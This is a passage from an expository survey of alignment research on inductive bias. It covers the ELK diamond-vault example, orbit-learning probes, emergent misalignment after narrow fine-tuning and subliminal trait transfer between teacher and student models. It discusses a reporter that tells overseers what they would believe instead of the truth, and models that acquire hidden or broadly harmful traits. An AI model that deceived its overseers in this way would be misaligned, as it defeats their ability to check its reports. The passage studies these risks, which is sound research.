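*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) works out the contrast between helper and predictor in much more detail. In its example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. A prediction model receives the camera's video so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People then approve plans whose predicted video looks good. But the video can also look good when a plan replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera.

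To predict that video correctly, the prediction model must have taken the tampering into account. So the developers add a reporter, a second output that uses the model's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on human answers, using only situations simple enough for people to tell what happened.

Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that this training could produce. They suppose that the prediction model and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The model's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human's has one for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

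The direct translator searches the model's points for the diamond and answers by converting what it finds into the human's terms. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe. In the training situations, people's beliefs are correct, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If a plan leaves the diamond gone but the video still shows it, the direct translator answers that it is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is still there. Christiano and his co-authors say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce.

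Harder training examples can penalize some reporters that simulate a human, but not all of them. To create such examples, a human could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results truthfully. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9, and an observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 notices nothing. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong and has a higher loss. But a reporter that simulates a more careful person, who checks for all 100 flaws, gets it right, even though it would still miss an attack that depends on physics no human understands.

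The next step is to give people AI assistants to help them understand more, for instance through iterated amplification. Christiano and his co-authors assume for the sake of argument that this works and that the assistants are honest. A reporter could then simulate the best-informed human that the assistants can produce. It would fail only when the prediction model contains information that even this human lacks. They think this could happen because adjusting a network's weights may find some kinds of knowledge with much less computation than anything resembling human science. If so, even a perfect imitation of an amplified overseer could give wrong answers to questions that the model had the information to answer correctly.

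Another proposal is to use human judgment about which explanations are plausible. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* illustrates it with photographs in which every husky stands on snow. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with white pixels at the bottom" fit these photographs equally well, but people find only the first believable. The method would search for instructions that people find plausible and that explain the data, then let people use them to label new cases. Christiano and his co-authors object that the best explanation of the vault's video might have no variable for diamonds, and people wouldn't know how to use it to answer a question about the diamond.

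Developers could also reward the reporter for a property that only the direct translator seems to have. For example, the direct translator's answers depend on the prediction model's internal state, so developers could reward reporters whose answers vary with that state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a human simulator could pass this test by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many stories that fit the video.

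All these counterexamples describe outcomes that training could produce in a simplified setting, and none shows that its outcome is likely. Christiano and his co-authors deliberately treat a possible failure as enough for a counterexample, because they want a method that works even in the worst case. They concede that real networks will reason in messier ways than a Bayes net, but doubt that this messiness would make honesty easier to train.

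*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) models an agent that answers questions from weather reports. The reports contain temperature, rainfall and wind, but not sunshine, so the developers can't check answers about sunshine directly. An honest agent gives its own best guess, while another agent gives whatever answer the evaluators would judge to be true. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce the honest agent, even if the feedback is never wrong during training.

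The words "is certain to" limit what this proves. The result covers training strategies that are indifferent between agents that perform optimally in every environment. Real training is not indifferent, since its inductive bias may make the honest agent far more or far less likely than the other one. The theorem shows that correct feedback alone can't certify honesty, but it doesn't estimate how often training would go wrong.

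### If motivations are only dispositions

Some philosophers would say that having a motivation is just being disposed to behave in certain ways, so it is misguided to talk about what a model "really" wants. Daniel Dennett defended a similar view, that a system has beliefs and desires if others can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent that has them. Amin and Singh view rewards similarly. They consider two reward functions to be representations of the same incentives if both lead to the same optimal behavior in every possible environment.

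This view handles the umbrella example well. If the rational commuter and the anti-rational one would behave identically in every situation, then on this view they want the same things. Dennett's version also determines which description to use, because it assumes the agent is rational. That is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, built into the definition of a desire. They could accept the definition and still point out that it doesn't come from observing the commuters' behavior.

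The view helps much less with the three imitators, because their dispositions differ. Even before anyone asks about the bolts, the helper is disposed to warn the engineer and the predictor is not. So a philosopher who identifies motivations with dispositions will agree that the three have different motivations and that the training answers don't reveal which imitator a developer has. The same is true of the direct translator and the human simulator. To rule out the human simulator, a developer has to know how the reporter would answer when people can't tell what happened, whether or not motivations are something further behind the answers.

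Dispositions can also include how a system would respond to changes in itself. Suppose an overseer sometimes forgets to convert inches to centimeters, and two models reproduce every answer, including the mistakes. The first model's goal is to give whatever answer the overseer gives. The second model's goal is to give the correct length, but it has copied the overseer's faulty method of calculating. When a developer improves both models' ability to plan and calculate, the first keeps making the overseer's mistakes and the second stops. If such responses count as dispositions, the two models had different motivations even while their answers were identical.

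## How inductive bias selects among computations that fit

Each training run produces one imitator, although many others would fit the overseer's answers just as well. Bayes' rule offers a simple account of why some of them turn up more often than others. It compares two hypotheses, A and B, as follows:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)]

The first bracket is the prior odds, or how much more probable A was than B before anyone saw the data. The second bracket compares how well the two predict the data. If A and B give the same probability to every recorded answer, the second bracket equals 1, so the posterior odds on the left equal the prior odds.

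The simplicity prior from the previous section halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit. If A takes 200 bits to describe and B takes 206, the prior odds are 2^6, or 64 to 1, in favor of A. With no other candidates, A has a probability of about 98.5 percent. Collecting a million more answers would leave the odds at 64 to 1 if A and B agree on those queries, but a single query on which they differ can reverse the odds. If B assigned the overseer's actual answer a probability of 0.99 and A assigned it 0.001, that answer would favor B by 990 to 1, and the overall odds would then be about 15 to 1 in favor of B.

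The formula does not favor faithful computations. If B is the overseer's own procedure and A is a shortcut that fails on unusual queries, the shortcut is 64 times as probable. The number of candidates matters too. If instead A is the only faithful computation and 640 unfaithful ones take 206 bits each, the unfaithful ones are together ten times as probable as A.

Six bits is also a tiny difference, which a change of programming language could easily reverse. Predicting what training will find requires a prior that comes from the training process.

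### Share of parameter space

For neural networks, one candidate is the share of parameter space, which is the probability that a network computes a given function f when its weights are drawn at random, as they are before training. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) write this share as P(f) in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. Among functions that fit the training data, the posterior probability is then proportional to P(f). Drawing random networks repeatedly and keeping only those that fit would give the same distribution.

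Suppose a network has two weights and answers yes to the query (x₁, x₂) if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. Both weights come from the same bell curve, so the pair (w₁, w₂) is equally likely to point in any direction. The only training example is a yes to the query (1, 0), which the network fits if w₁ is positive. This holds for a 180-degree range of directions. On the new query (1, 1), the network answers yes if w₁ + w₂ is positive, which holds for 135 of those 180 degrees. The odds are therefore 3 to 1 in favor of yes, although the training example provides no information about w₂.

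In 2018, Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that random, untrained networks are strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues then tested whether ordinary training preserves this bias. For each experiment, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks on a yes/no task, such as classifying small images or film reviews. They stopped each run once the network labeled every training example correctly, then counted how often the networks produced each pattern of labels on a test set. They compared these counts with the Bayesian posterior, estimated with an approximation for very wide networks.

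The two agreed closely. The posterior probabilities of functions that fit the training data varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training mostly found the few with the highest probabilities. The researchers concluded that the architecture is the main source of the bias and that the choice of optimizer matters less.

Inductive bias helps explain why networks do well on held-out tests, but it explains less about how they respond to unusual queries. Mingard and his co-authors treated two networks as having the same function if they gave the same labels to the test examples, so an imitator that behaves normally except after a rare pattern would usually count as identical to one without that flaw.

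Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, tried to measure the share for a single trained network. They start from its weights, move in a random direction until the network's answers differ from the original's by 0.01 nats on average, and record the distance. The volume of the region in which the answers stay this close is proportional to the average of the nth power of this distance across all directions, where n is the number of weights. With 1,000 weights, a direction with twice the distance counts 2^1000 times as much, so the average depends almost entirely on rare directions with long distances, which random sampling will miss. They therefore sample more often from directions in which the answers change slowly, and correct for this afterward.

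Scherlis and Belrose estimate a probability of one in 10^360,000,000 for Pythia 31M, a small language model, which corresponds to a description of about 1.2 billion bits. They say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth, and an error of one part in a million in that length would amount to 1,200 bits. This method therefore could not show which of two computations has a 6-bit advantage.

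The method can detect larger differences. The researchers trained two image classifiers, one of which was also trained to do badly on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network still reached a low training loss but generalized worse. By the end of training, it occupied a smaller volume than the normal network, as one would expect if it had learned something more complicated, but its volume had been larger for much of the training.

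A computation's share also depends on the size of its weights and on how well it tolerates small errors in them. In the earlier network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, the weights 2 and 3 give the same function as 0.1 and 60. But if the starting weights are drawn from a standard bell curve, the probability density at the first pair is about 10^779 times the density at the second. A computation that tolerates small errors has a larger share because networks with slightly different weights do nearly the same thing.

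### Where gradient descent departs from the Bayesian picture

Developers start from one network and improve it by gradient descent, rather than drawing random networks until one fits. Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably doesn't sample from the Bayesian posterior, and there are several reasons to agree.

First, the trained network still depends on its starting weights. In the two-weight example, gradient descent on the query (1, 0) never changes w₂, because the query's second number is zero. Suppose training takes small steps and stops as soon as the network answers yes to this query. In half of all runs, w₁ is already positive, so training stops immediately, and the network answers yes to (1, 1) 75 percent of the time. In the other half, w₁ ends just above zero and w₂ keeps its random starting value, so the network answers yes to (1, 1) 50 percent of the time. Across all runs,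 it answers yes to (1, 1) 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for random sampling.

Gradient descent also moves faster where the loss is steeper. Suppose the loss curves four times as strongly in one direction as in another. With plenty of data, a Bayesian sampler's weights would spread about half as widely in the steeper direction as in the other. Across many runs of plain gradient descent from random starting weights, that ratio keeps falling, from 1/20 after one unit of training time to 1/400 after two.

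Developers compute each training step from a random batch of examples, which adds noise. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that noise would turn training into a Bayesian sampler, but only if it were constant and equally strong in every direction. Scherlis and Belrose point out that real noise is stronger in the steeper directions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) finds that developers can still approximate Bayesian inference if they choose the step size, batch size and scaling of the updates for that purpose. They usually choose these settings to reduce the loss quickly.

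Scherlis and Belrose prefer a weaker hypothesis, that volume determines how often training ends up in one low-loss region rather than another, but not where it ends up within that region. This seems plausible and fits the results on poisoned networks, but Scherlis and Belrose say more research is needed to confirm any specific version. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) had already conjectured that simple estimates of accessible volume might not carry over to networks trained in this way, partly because the volume grows so quickly as networks widen.

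The order in which a network learns features can also decide which of two rules it follows. Suppose a model can use two features, u and v, that both equal the correct answer on every training query. The network represents u twice as strongly as v, so its output is 2au + bv, where a and b are weights that start at zero. The factor of 2 makes each step of gradient descent change a twice as much as b. Training stops when 2a + b = 1, which gives a = 0.4 and b = 0.2. On a new query with u = 1 and v = −1, the output is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the model mostly follows u.

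The training answers gave no reason to prefer u over v. The model relies on u because it was easier to use, and once the model fits the data, no error remains from which it could learn to rely on v. In a pretrained model, earlier training determines which features are strong.

Prior odds are still useful, but they depend on the whole training procedure and can't be inferred from a program's length. They also don't always strongly favor one computation. McCoy's hundred copies of BERT started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same sentence pairs, yet only some learned to use grammar.

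### A test with planetary orbits

A trained model has its own inductive bias, which affects how it learns a new task when developers fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller dataset). In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use this bias to investigate what the original training taught the model. They start from the no-free-lunch theorem, which states, roughly, that if every function were equally likely to have produced the data, no learning method would beat any other on average. A method that learns well must therefore favor some functions over others, and researchers can find out which by giving it a little data and seeing how it predicts the rest.

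The researchers call their method an inductive bias probe. In one test, the model first learns to predict random walks along a line with five positions. Each walk starts at position 1, and each symbol moves the walker left or right or leaves it in place. The researchers then randomly assign each position a label of 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on 100 walks labeled by their final position, and record how it labels other walks. They repeat this for 100 such datasets.

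The walks "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. A model that keeps track of the position should therefore give them the same label, whatever the labels are. One score measures how consistently a model does this. A model that labels everything 0 would also do well on this score, so a second score measures whether walks that end at different positions receive different labels. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

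Five kinds of network predicted a legal next move 100 percent of the time. But on the probe, a transformer scored only 0.48 and 0.68, while an LSTM, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The networks had seen the same kind of data, so the architecture evidently affected what they learned.

In Othello, the models tended to confuse different boards that allow the same legal moves. When fine-tuned to draw the board, a model often drew the wrong one but still got the legal moves right. One would expect this from next-move training, which rewards a model for telling two boards apart only when they lead to different moves.

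The probe scores are not fully reliable. The pretrained Othello transformer scored no better on the probe than one that started from random weights. But when both learned to judge which player had more discs on the board, the pretrained one was right 96 percent of the time and the other 75 percent. Pretraining had clearly taught it something useful about the board that the probe did not detect. Scores also change a lot with the number of fine-tuning examples. Across the five kinds of network, better probe scores did correlate with better performance on new tasks, though five is a small sample.

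The main experiment concerned planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler described these as ellipses, which made it possible to predict planets' positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies, proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Vafa and his co-authors trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, its squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 that of a baseline that repeats the previous position.

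The researchers then used the probe to test whether the model had a bias toward Newtonian mechanics. In Newton's theory, a planet's next position depends on its state, meaning the masses and the relative positions and velocities. They fine-tuned the model on 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of this state. The model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

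They also fine-tuned it to predict the force itself and had a program search for a formula that matched its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. One of them was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. As a check, the researchers gave the true states to a simple method that copies the answers of the most similar known cases, and the program then recovered Newton's law all five times. This shows the task was possible for a learner that already had the masses and distances, which the transformer had to work out from positions.

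A planet's mass is hard to infer from its orbit, because a heavy planet and a light one follow the same path around a much heavier sun. To address this, the researchers included two true force values from each test orbit in the training data. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the model again failed to recover the law.

### Curve fitting or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied that the failure came from particular design choices. The 2025 model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol with a random starting representation, so it had to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu's team found that a linear readout of the published model's symbols explained only 86 percent of the variation in the true coordinates. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A model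 that locates planets this poorly can't accurately compute distances or their inverse squares.

Researchers gave transformers orbital coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training inputs so that small prediction errors would not build up. The models then predicted orbits well, but they did so by fitting ellipses. To get models that calculated orbits from gravitational force, as Newton did, the researchers also had to limit how many past positions the models could see.

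Newton's method can predict a planet's next position from its current and previous positions. Suppose a planet moves around the sun on a circle of radius 1, in units where the sun's pull at that distance is also 1. It is now at (1, 0), and 0.2 time units ago it was at (0.9801, −0.1987). Without gravity, it would continue in a straight line to (1.0199, 0.1987) after another 0.2 time units. The sun's pull shifts it by 0.2² = 0.04 toward the center, so the predicted position is (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

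Liu and his co-authors compared models that could see 2 and 100 past positions by checking which quantities a linear readout could recover from their internal activations:

| Positions the model can see | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

The figures are shares of the variation explained. Changing one design setting therefore shifted the model from one way of predicting orbits to another. The restriction made ellipse fitting harder but not impossible, since two exact positions determine the whole orbit if the sun's mass is known.

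The model given 100 positions also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between the two models by prediction error would have picked the one that fitted ellipses. If the imitated system computed forces, the developer would have rejected the model whose computation was closer to the original.

This reply explains much of the original failure, but not all of it. Liu and his co-authors used simpler data, with one planet and the same sun every time. A linear readout also shows only that a quantity is present in the activations. Vafa and his co-authors designed their probe to find out what a model relies on when it learns a new task, which could differ from what can be read out of it. Liu and his co-authors also suggest that a model that computes forces would perform better in situations unlike its training data,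 but they call this speculation.

### Narrow and general misalignment

Large language models provide a more worrying example of two solutions that fit the same data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on insecure code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then also gave harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it with other narrow datasets, such as risky financial advice.

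A model trained on bad financial advice could fit the data by learning a narrow solution, giving bad advice about money and behaving normally otherwise, or a general one, giving bad advice about everything. Both solutions predict the training answers, so the data alone don't determine which one the model learns. Experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. Many people would have guessed that training finds the narrow solution, since it changes less of the model's behavior.

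Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied this choice directly in a 2026 paper. They first showed that the model can learn the narrow solution when the loss includes a penalty for changing its behavior in other domains. The penalty was the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original on queries from those domains, so it would be large for a model that gave bad advice everywhere and almost zero for one that gave it only in the training domain. When they removed the penalty and continued training on the harmful answers, the model went back to the general solution.

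That reversal is informative because the model was already at the narrow solution. If both solutions had been equally good by the standard that training applies, it would have had no reason to leave. The researchers used three measures to explain why it did:

- Efficiency is how low the training loss gets for a change to the model of a given size. A model can often reduce its loss a little by becoming more confident, so a comparison is fair only if the changes are equally large. The general solution had the lower loss.
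- Stability is how little the loss rises when someone disturbs the solution at random. The general solution was more stable.
- Influence on pretraining text is how much the change affects the model's predictions for the kind of text it originally learned from. The general solution had more influence there too.

Efficiency and stability correspond to the small weights and tolerance to errors that enlarge a computation's share of parameter space. The third measure suggests that the advantage comes from pretraining. Knowing whether a writer is malicious often helps predict what they will write, while knowing whether they are malicious only about finance helps much less often. Pretraining may therefore have given the model a strong feature for general harmfulness, which fine-tuning used for the same reason that the model in the earlier example relied on u.

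In terms of Bayes' rule, the penalty adds queries on which the two solutions differ. This changes how well each solution fits the data but not their prior odds, so when the penalty is removed, the prior odds again determine which one is selected.

Zhang and her co-authors tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule could make a narrower solution easier to reach. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice under different schedules, then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behavior in other domains than the other. The differences they found were small and shrank as they tested the models on more answers, which suggests they were probably mostly noise. In most of their experiments, misalignment in other domains increased as the training loss fell. This fits the claim that the general solution is easier to reach, although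 the search covered only one dataset and a few kinds of schedule.

They also fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had written on a website where readers vote on answers. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted answers caused some. A general solution of giving bad answers everywhere can't explain the misalignment from the upvoted answers, since those answers were good. Part of the effect may be that any further training erodes a model's earlier safety training, a possibility that Zhang and her co-authors also raise.

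Other work questions how well researchers have measured the effect. In early experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment scores shift substantially when a different judge rates the same answers, and that the scores don't separate harmful intent from a general loss of ability. It treats why narrow training generalizes so broadly as an open question.

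These doubts concern the size and nature of the effect more than its existence, since *An Emergent Mirage* also produced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning. The survey may be the most useful part of the evidence for a developer who trains an imitator. The penalty that produced the narrow solution works only for someone who already suspects that a general solution exists and has queries from other domains to test for it. The surveyed experts did not suspect this, and a low loss on the financial questions would not have given them reason to.

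## What a student inherits beyond the training answers

Someone who read the training answers might have become suspicious of the bad financial advice that produced emergent misalignment. But a model can also pick up a trait from answers that show readers no sign of it. It can also reproduce another model's answers without acquiring an ability that the other model still has. A developer who looked only at the imitation loss would notice neither problem.

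### Preferences passed on through numbers

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described the first effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published a later version in 2026. In their main experiment, a teacher model instructed to love owls continues sequences of numbers. The researchers remove any completion that refers to the trait and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student is another copy of the original model, without the instruction, yet it comes to prefer owls too. The team also found the effect when the teacher produced code or written reasoning, and found that a student can acquire misaligned behavior in this way.

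Skills can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, with 95.2 percent accuracy, and then answered unrelated instructions. Training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 percent. Inherited preferences can also affect images. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) passed a preference for an animal to a student through numbers, then used the student to process prompts for an image generator. The generator drew that animal more often than it did with the original model.

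The numbers carry information about the trait, although no reader can see it in them. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) use the KL divergence to prove that, under mild conditions, the teacher's own instruction predicts its answers better on average than any other. They tested this on number sequences from teachers told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The original model's loss on these sequences was 0.516 with its default instruction and 0.410 with the teacher's. In 18 of 20 attempts, a program that searched for low-loss instructions found one that named the right animal. A student can therefore reduce its imitation loss by becoming more like a model that loves the teacher's favorite animal.

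### Why matching unrelated answers moves the student towards the teacher

Many other changes to the student's weights would reduce the loss on number sequences. Cloud's team proved a theorem that helps explain why training produces one that transfers the teacher's preference. The theorem applies to a student that starts with the teacher's weights and takes one small gradient descent step on the teacher's outputs.

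Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate the core of the proof in a few lines of algebra. Let Δ be the change that the teacher's own training made to the shared starting weights. For small changes, each output shifts in proportion to the weights, so the teacher's outputs on the student's queries differ from the student's by JΔ. Here J is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. If the loss is the squared difference between the outputs, one gradient step changes the student's weights by

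step = η JᵀJΔ

where η sets the size of the step. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ entry by entry and add up the products:

Δ · step = η Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|²

The right side is a sum of squares, so it is never negative, and it is positive whenever the teacher's change affects the answers the student trains on. If the teacher's change was one small step towards loving owls, moving partly in the same direction also moves the student towards loving owls, whatever the queries are about.

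A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this happens. Its answer to a number query is a + b, and its preference for owls is a. The teacher and student both start with both weights at zero. Owl training raises the teacher's a to 0.1, which also raises its number answer to 0.1. The student trains on that number answer alone. Each step raises the student's a and b equally, so training ends with both at 0.05. The student then matches the teacher's number answer exactly and has half of the teacher's preference for owls.

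Suppose instead that the student starts with a = 0.3 and b = −0.1, so its number answer is 0.2. To match the teacher, it has to lower both weights by 0.05, which reduces its preference for owls from 0.30 to 0.25. When the two models start with different weights, the gap between their number answers mostly reflects that initial difference, and closing it can move the preference for owls either way. All of these students end with an imitation loss of zero.

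The theorem guarantees nothing about later steps, because J changes as the student's weights change. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines a full training run, using a small network that Cloud's team had also studied. The network has ten outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognize digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, so it never sees a digit or a label.

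Over 100 runs, the students recognized 55.3 percent of digits on average, where guessing would give about 10 percent. At 78 percent of the training steps, the direction that reduced the imitation loss also reduced the error on digits. The directions for reducing imitation loss and digit error were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the slight overlap added up over the run. When the researchers removed this overlap from every step, average accuracy fell to 10.1 percent. The imitation loss curves looked the same with and without the removal, so nobody could tell from them which students had learned to recognize digits.

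This removal isn't a practical remedy, because it requires knowing the trait and having labeled examples of it. Kitkana and Arora also tried a more general remedy, a penalty that keeps the student's extra outputs close to their original values early in training, but the students still reached 49.0 percent.

Training one group of outputs affects the other because both are computed from the same hidden layers. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives a derivation along these lines, which also explains why noise works better than ordinary images. Noise activates all the directions in the hidden layers, while structured images may miss the ones that matter for digits.

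Developers rarely train on random noise, so Zhang and Chen also tested a more ordinary kind of imitation. They trained a network to recognize both digits and clothing, then made a teacher by training a copy further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student started from the uncorrupted network and learned to match only the teacher's digit outputs on pictures of digits. In a very narrow network, students confused trousers and sandals at 41 percent of the teacher's rate, with a standard error of 16 points. Wider networks passed on less of the confusion, and convolutional networks passed on almost none. Simulated quantum networks, the paper's main subject, passed on 95 percent. The swapped labels changed the convolutional teachers' weights but barely affected their digit outputs, so JΔ contained almost no information about the swap.

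### A steering vector

The theorem explains why the student moves towards the teacher but not what changes inside a language model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the teacher's instruction works much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar one. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to shift its behavior, for example towards talking about cats.

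The teacher's vector is the average difference in activations with and without the instruction, and the student's is the average difference before and after fine-tuning. The two vectors became more similar during training. For students that had learned from a teacher without a preference, the similarity stayed at about 0.1.

Similarity alone would not show that the vectors cause the preference, so the researchers intervened on both models:

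- They removed the teacher's vector while the teacher, still under its instruction, generated numbers. Students that trained on these numbers acquired almost none of the preference.
- They dropped the instruction and added the vector instead. The resulting numbers did pass on the preference.
- They added the student's vector to the original model, which then showed the preference without any fine-tuning. Undoing the change along that vector in the student removed more than half of the behavior.

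The last figure leaves a good part of the student's behavior unexplained, but the account also predicts which traits will transfer. Steering the original model had no effect for four of the 16 animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), and students didn't acquire a preference for any of these four.

This also explains how a student can pick up a preference for cats from a teacher's numbers. Adding the vector changes the model's answers about animals in a meaningful way, and it also shifts the model's choice of numbers, though that shift has no meaning. The student learns the vector because it helps predict the numbers, and its answers about animals change as a side effect. Blank's team found that students learned even random vectors from a steered teacher's outputs, though these vectors usually had no recognizable effect on the models' outputs.

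Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning depends on the details of fine-tuning. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. Blank's team found subliminal learning only with LoRA and only with optimizers that adjust the step size separately for each weight. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also produced it with plain gradient descent on all the weights of a small language model, so neither condition is always necessary.

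The effect can also depend on the system prompt, the general instructions at the start of a conversation. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that a student's preference weakens or disappears when the system prompt differs between training and testing. A developer who tests with a different prompt could therefore miss a trait that users would encounter with the training prompt.

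A trait's failure to transfer in one setup is also weak evidence that the data are harmless. Hu and his co-authors recovered the teacher's trait from number sequences that had not changed the student's preferences. They then changed how the student trained, for instance by adjusting only the numbers that represent each word at the input, and some models that had shown no effect acquired the trait. Inductive bias determined whether the student learned the trait, as it does for other computations that fit the same answers.

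The student may acquire a slightly different trait from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, told a teacher that its favorite color was emerald. The student's probability of naming green then grew by a larger factor than its probability of naming emerald. In 678 of 900 combinations of traits and training conditions, some other trait, often a closely related one, gained more than the teacher's own. A developer who tested only for the teacher's exact preference would underestimate how much the student had changed.

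### Transfer between different models

Cloud's team did not find transfer between models with independent starting weights. Blank's team suggests this is because different models represent the same concept differently, so a vector that helps one model predict its own numbers may not help another. When Blank's team added a model's own vector for a trait, that model became worse at predicting the numbers that another model had generated with the same trait.

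Tang and her co-authors tested this more thoroughly with versions of Pythia, a family of small language models. Some versions share their starting weights, some saw the training text in the same order, and some share neither. The teachers learned to prefer an animal and then generated numbers to train the students. Each student had a matching control, which trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The researchers tried many training settings and counted the runs in which the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control.

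| What teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The medians leave out every run that failed to beat all the controls, so they overstate the typical effect. In the last row, this excludes about four runs in five, and half of the remaining runs gained less than one percentage point. The effect is still real, since 5,010 runs in that row beat every control and chance alone would rarely have produced more than 586.

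Tang's team also found transfer between models trained on different text datasets, and between Pythia and OLMo, two model families with different architectures. Within OLMo, the median gain was 9.6 points when both models were the same and between 2.1 and 3.4 points when they differed. Shared starting weights gave no clear advantage within OLMo unless the models were also identical in every other way.

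The theorem shows that shared starting weights are enough for a first step towards the teacher, but not that they are necessary, so these results don't contradict it. They show that a developer can't rule out transfer by choosing a different model as the student. Part of the signal seems to be how often the teacher used each number. When the researchers replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only those frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the preference, and OLMo students acquired 5 to 36 percent.

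The size of the effect in practice is uncertain. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Most of the detailed experiments used models with 160 million weights and harmless preferences for animals.

Training on the teacher's probabilities may make transfer easier. In a second set of experiments, the student wrote ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next word. Students acquired the preference in all four combinations of starting weights and data order, with no consistent advantage for teacher-student pairs from the same model. The signal was less hidden here because the teacher's probabilities included those for animal names, and removing the names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer. The bird experiment described earlier suggested that a student trained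 on a teacher's logits keeps more of what the teacher represents. By the same reasoning, it may also keep more of what developers would rather leave out.

A human overseer has no weights to share with a model, so the theorem does not apply when a model imitates a person who works alone. In iterated amplification, however, the person's answers include text from copies of the current model. If developers start the next model from the same weights, it shares those weights with part of the system it imitates. The person may rewrite the text enough to destroy any hidden signal, but none of these experiments tested that.

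### A student that inherits less

A student can also end up with less than its teacher. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) studies unlearning, which is training meant to remove an ability from a model. The usual methods mostly suppress the ability, so the model stops showing it, but a little fine-tuning on relevant examples brings it back.

The researchers first asked whether perfect imitation would solve this. They trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and a second one, called the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs on both languages. For comparison, they trained a network with fresh random weights to match the same outputs. In both cases the imitation loss fell almost to zero.

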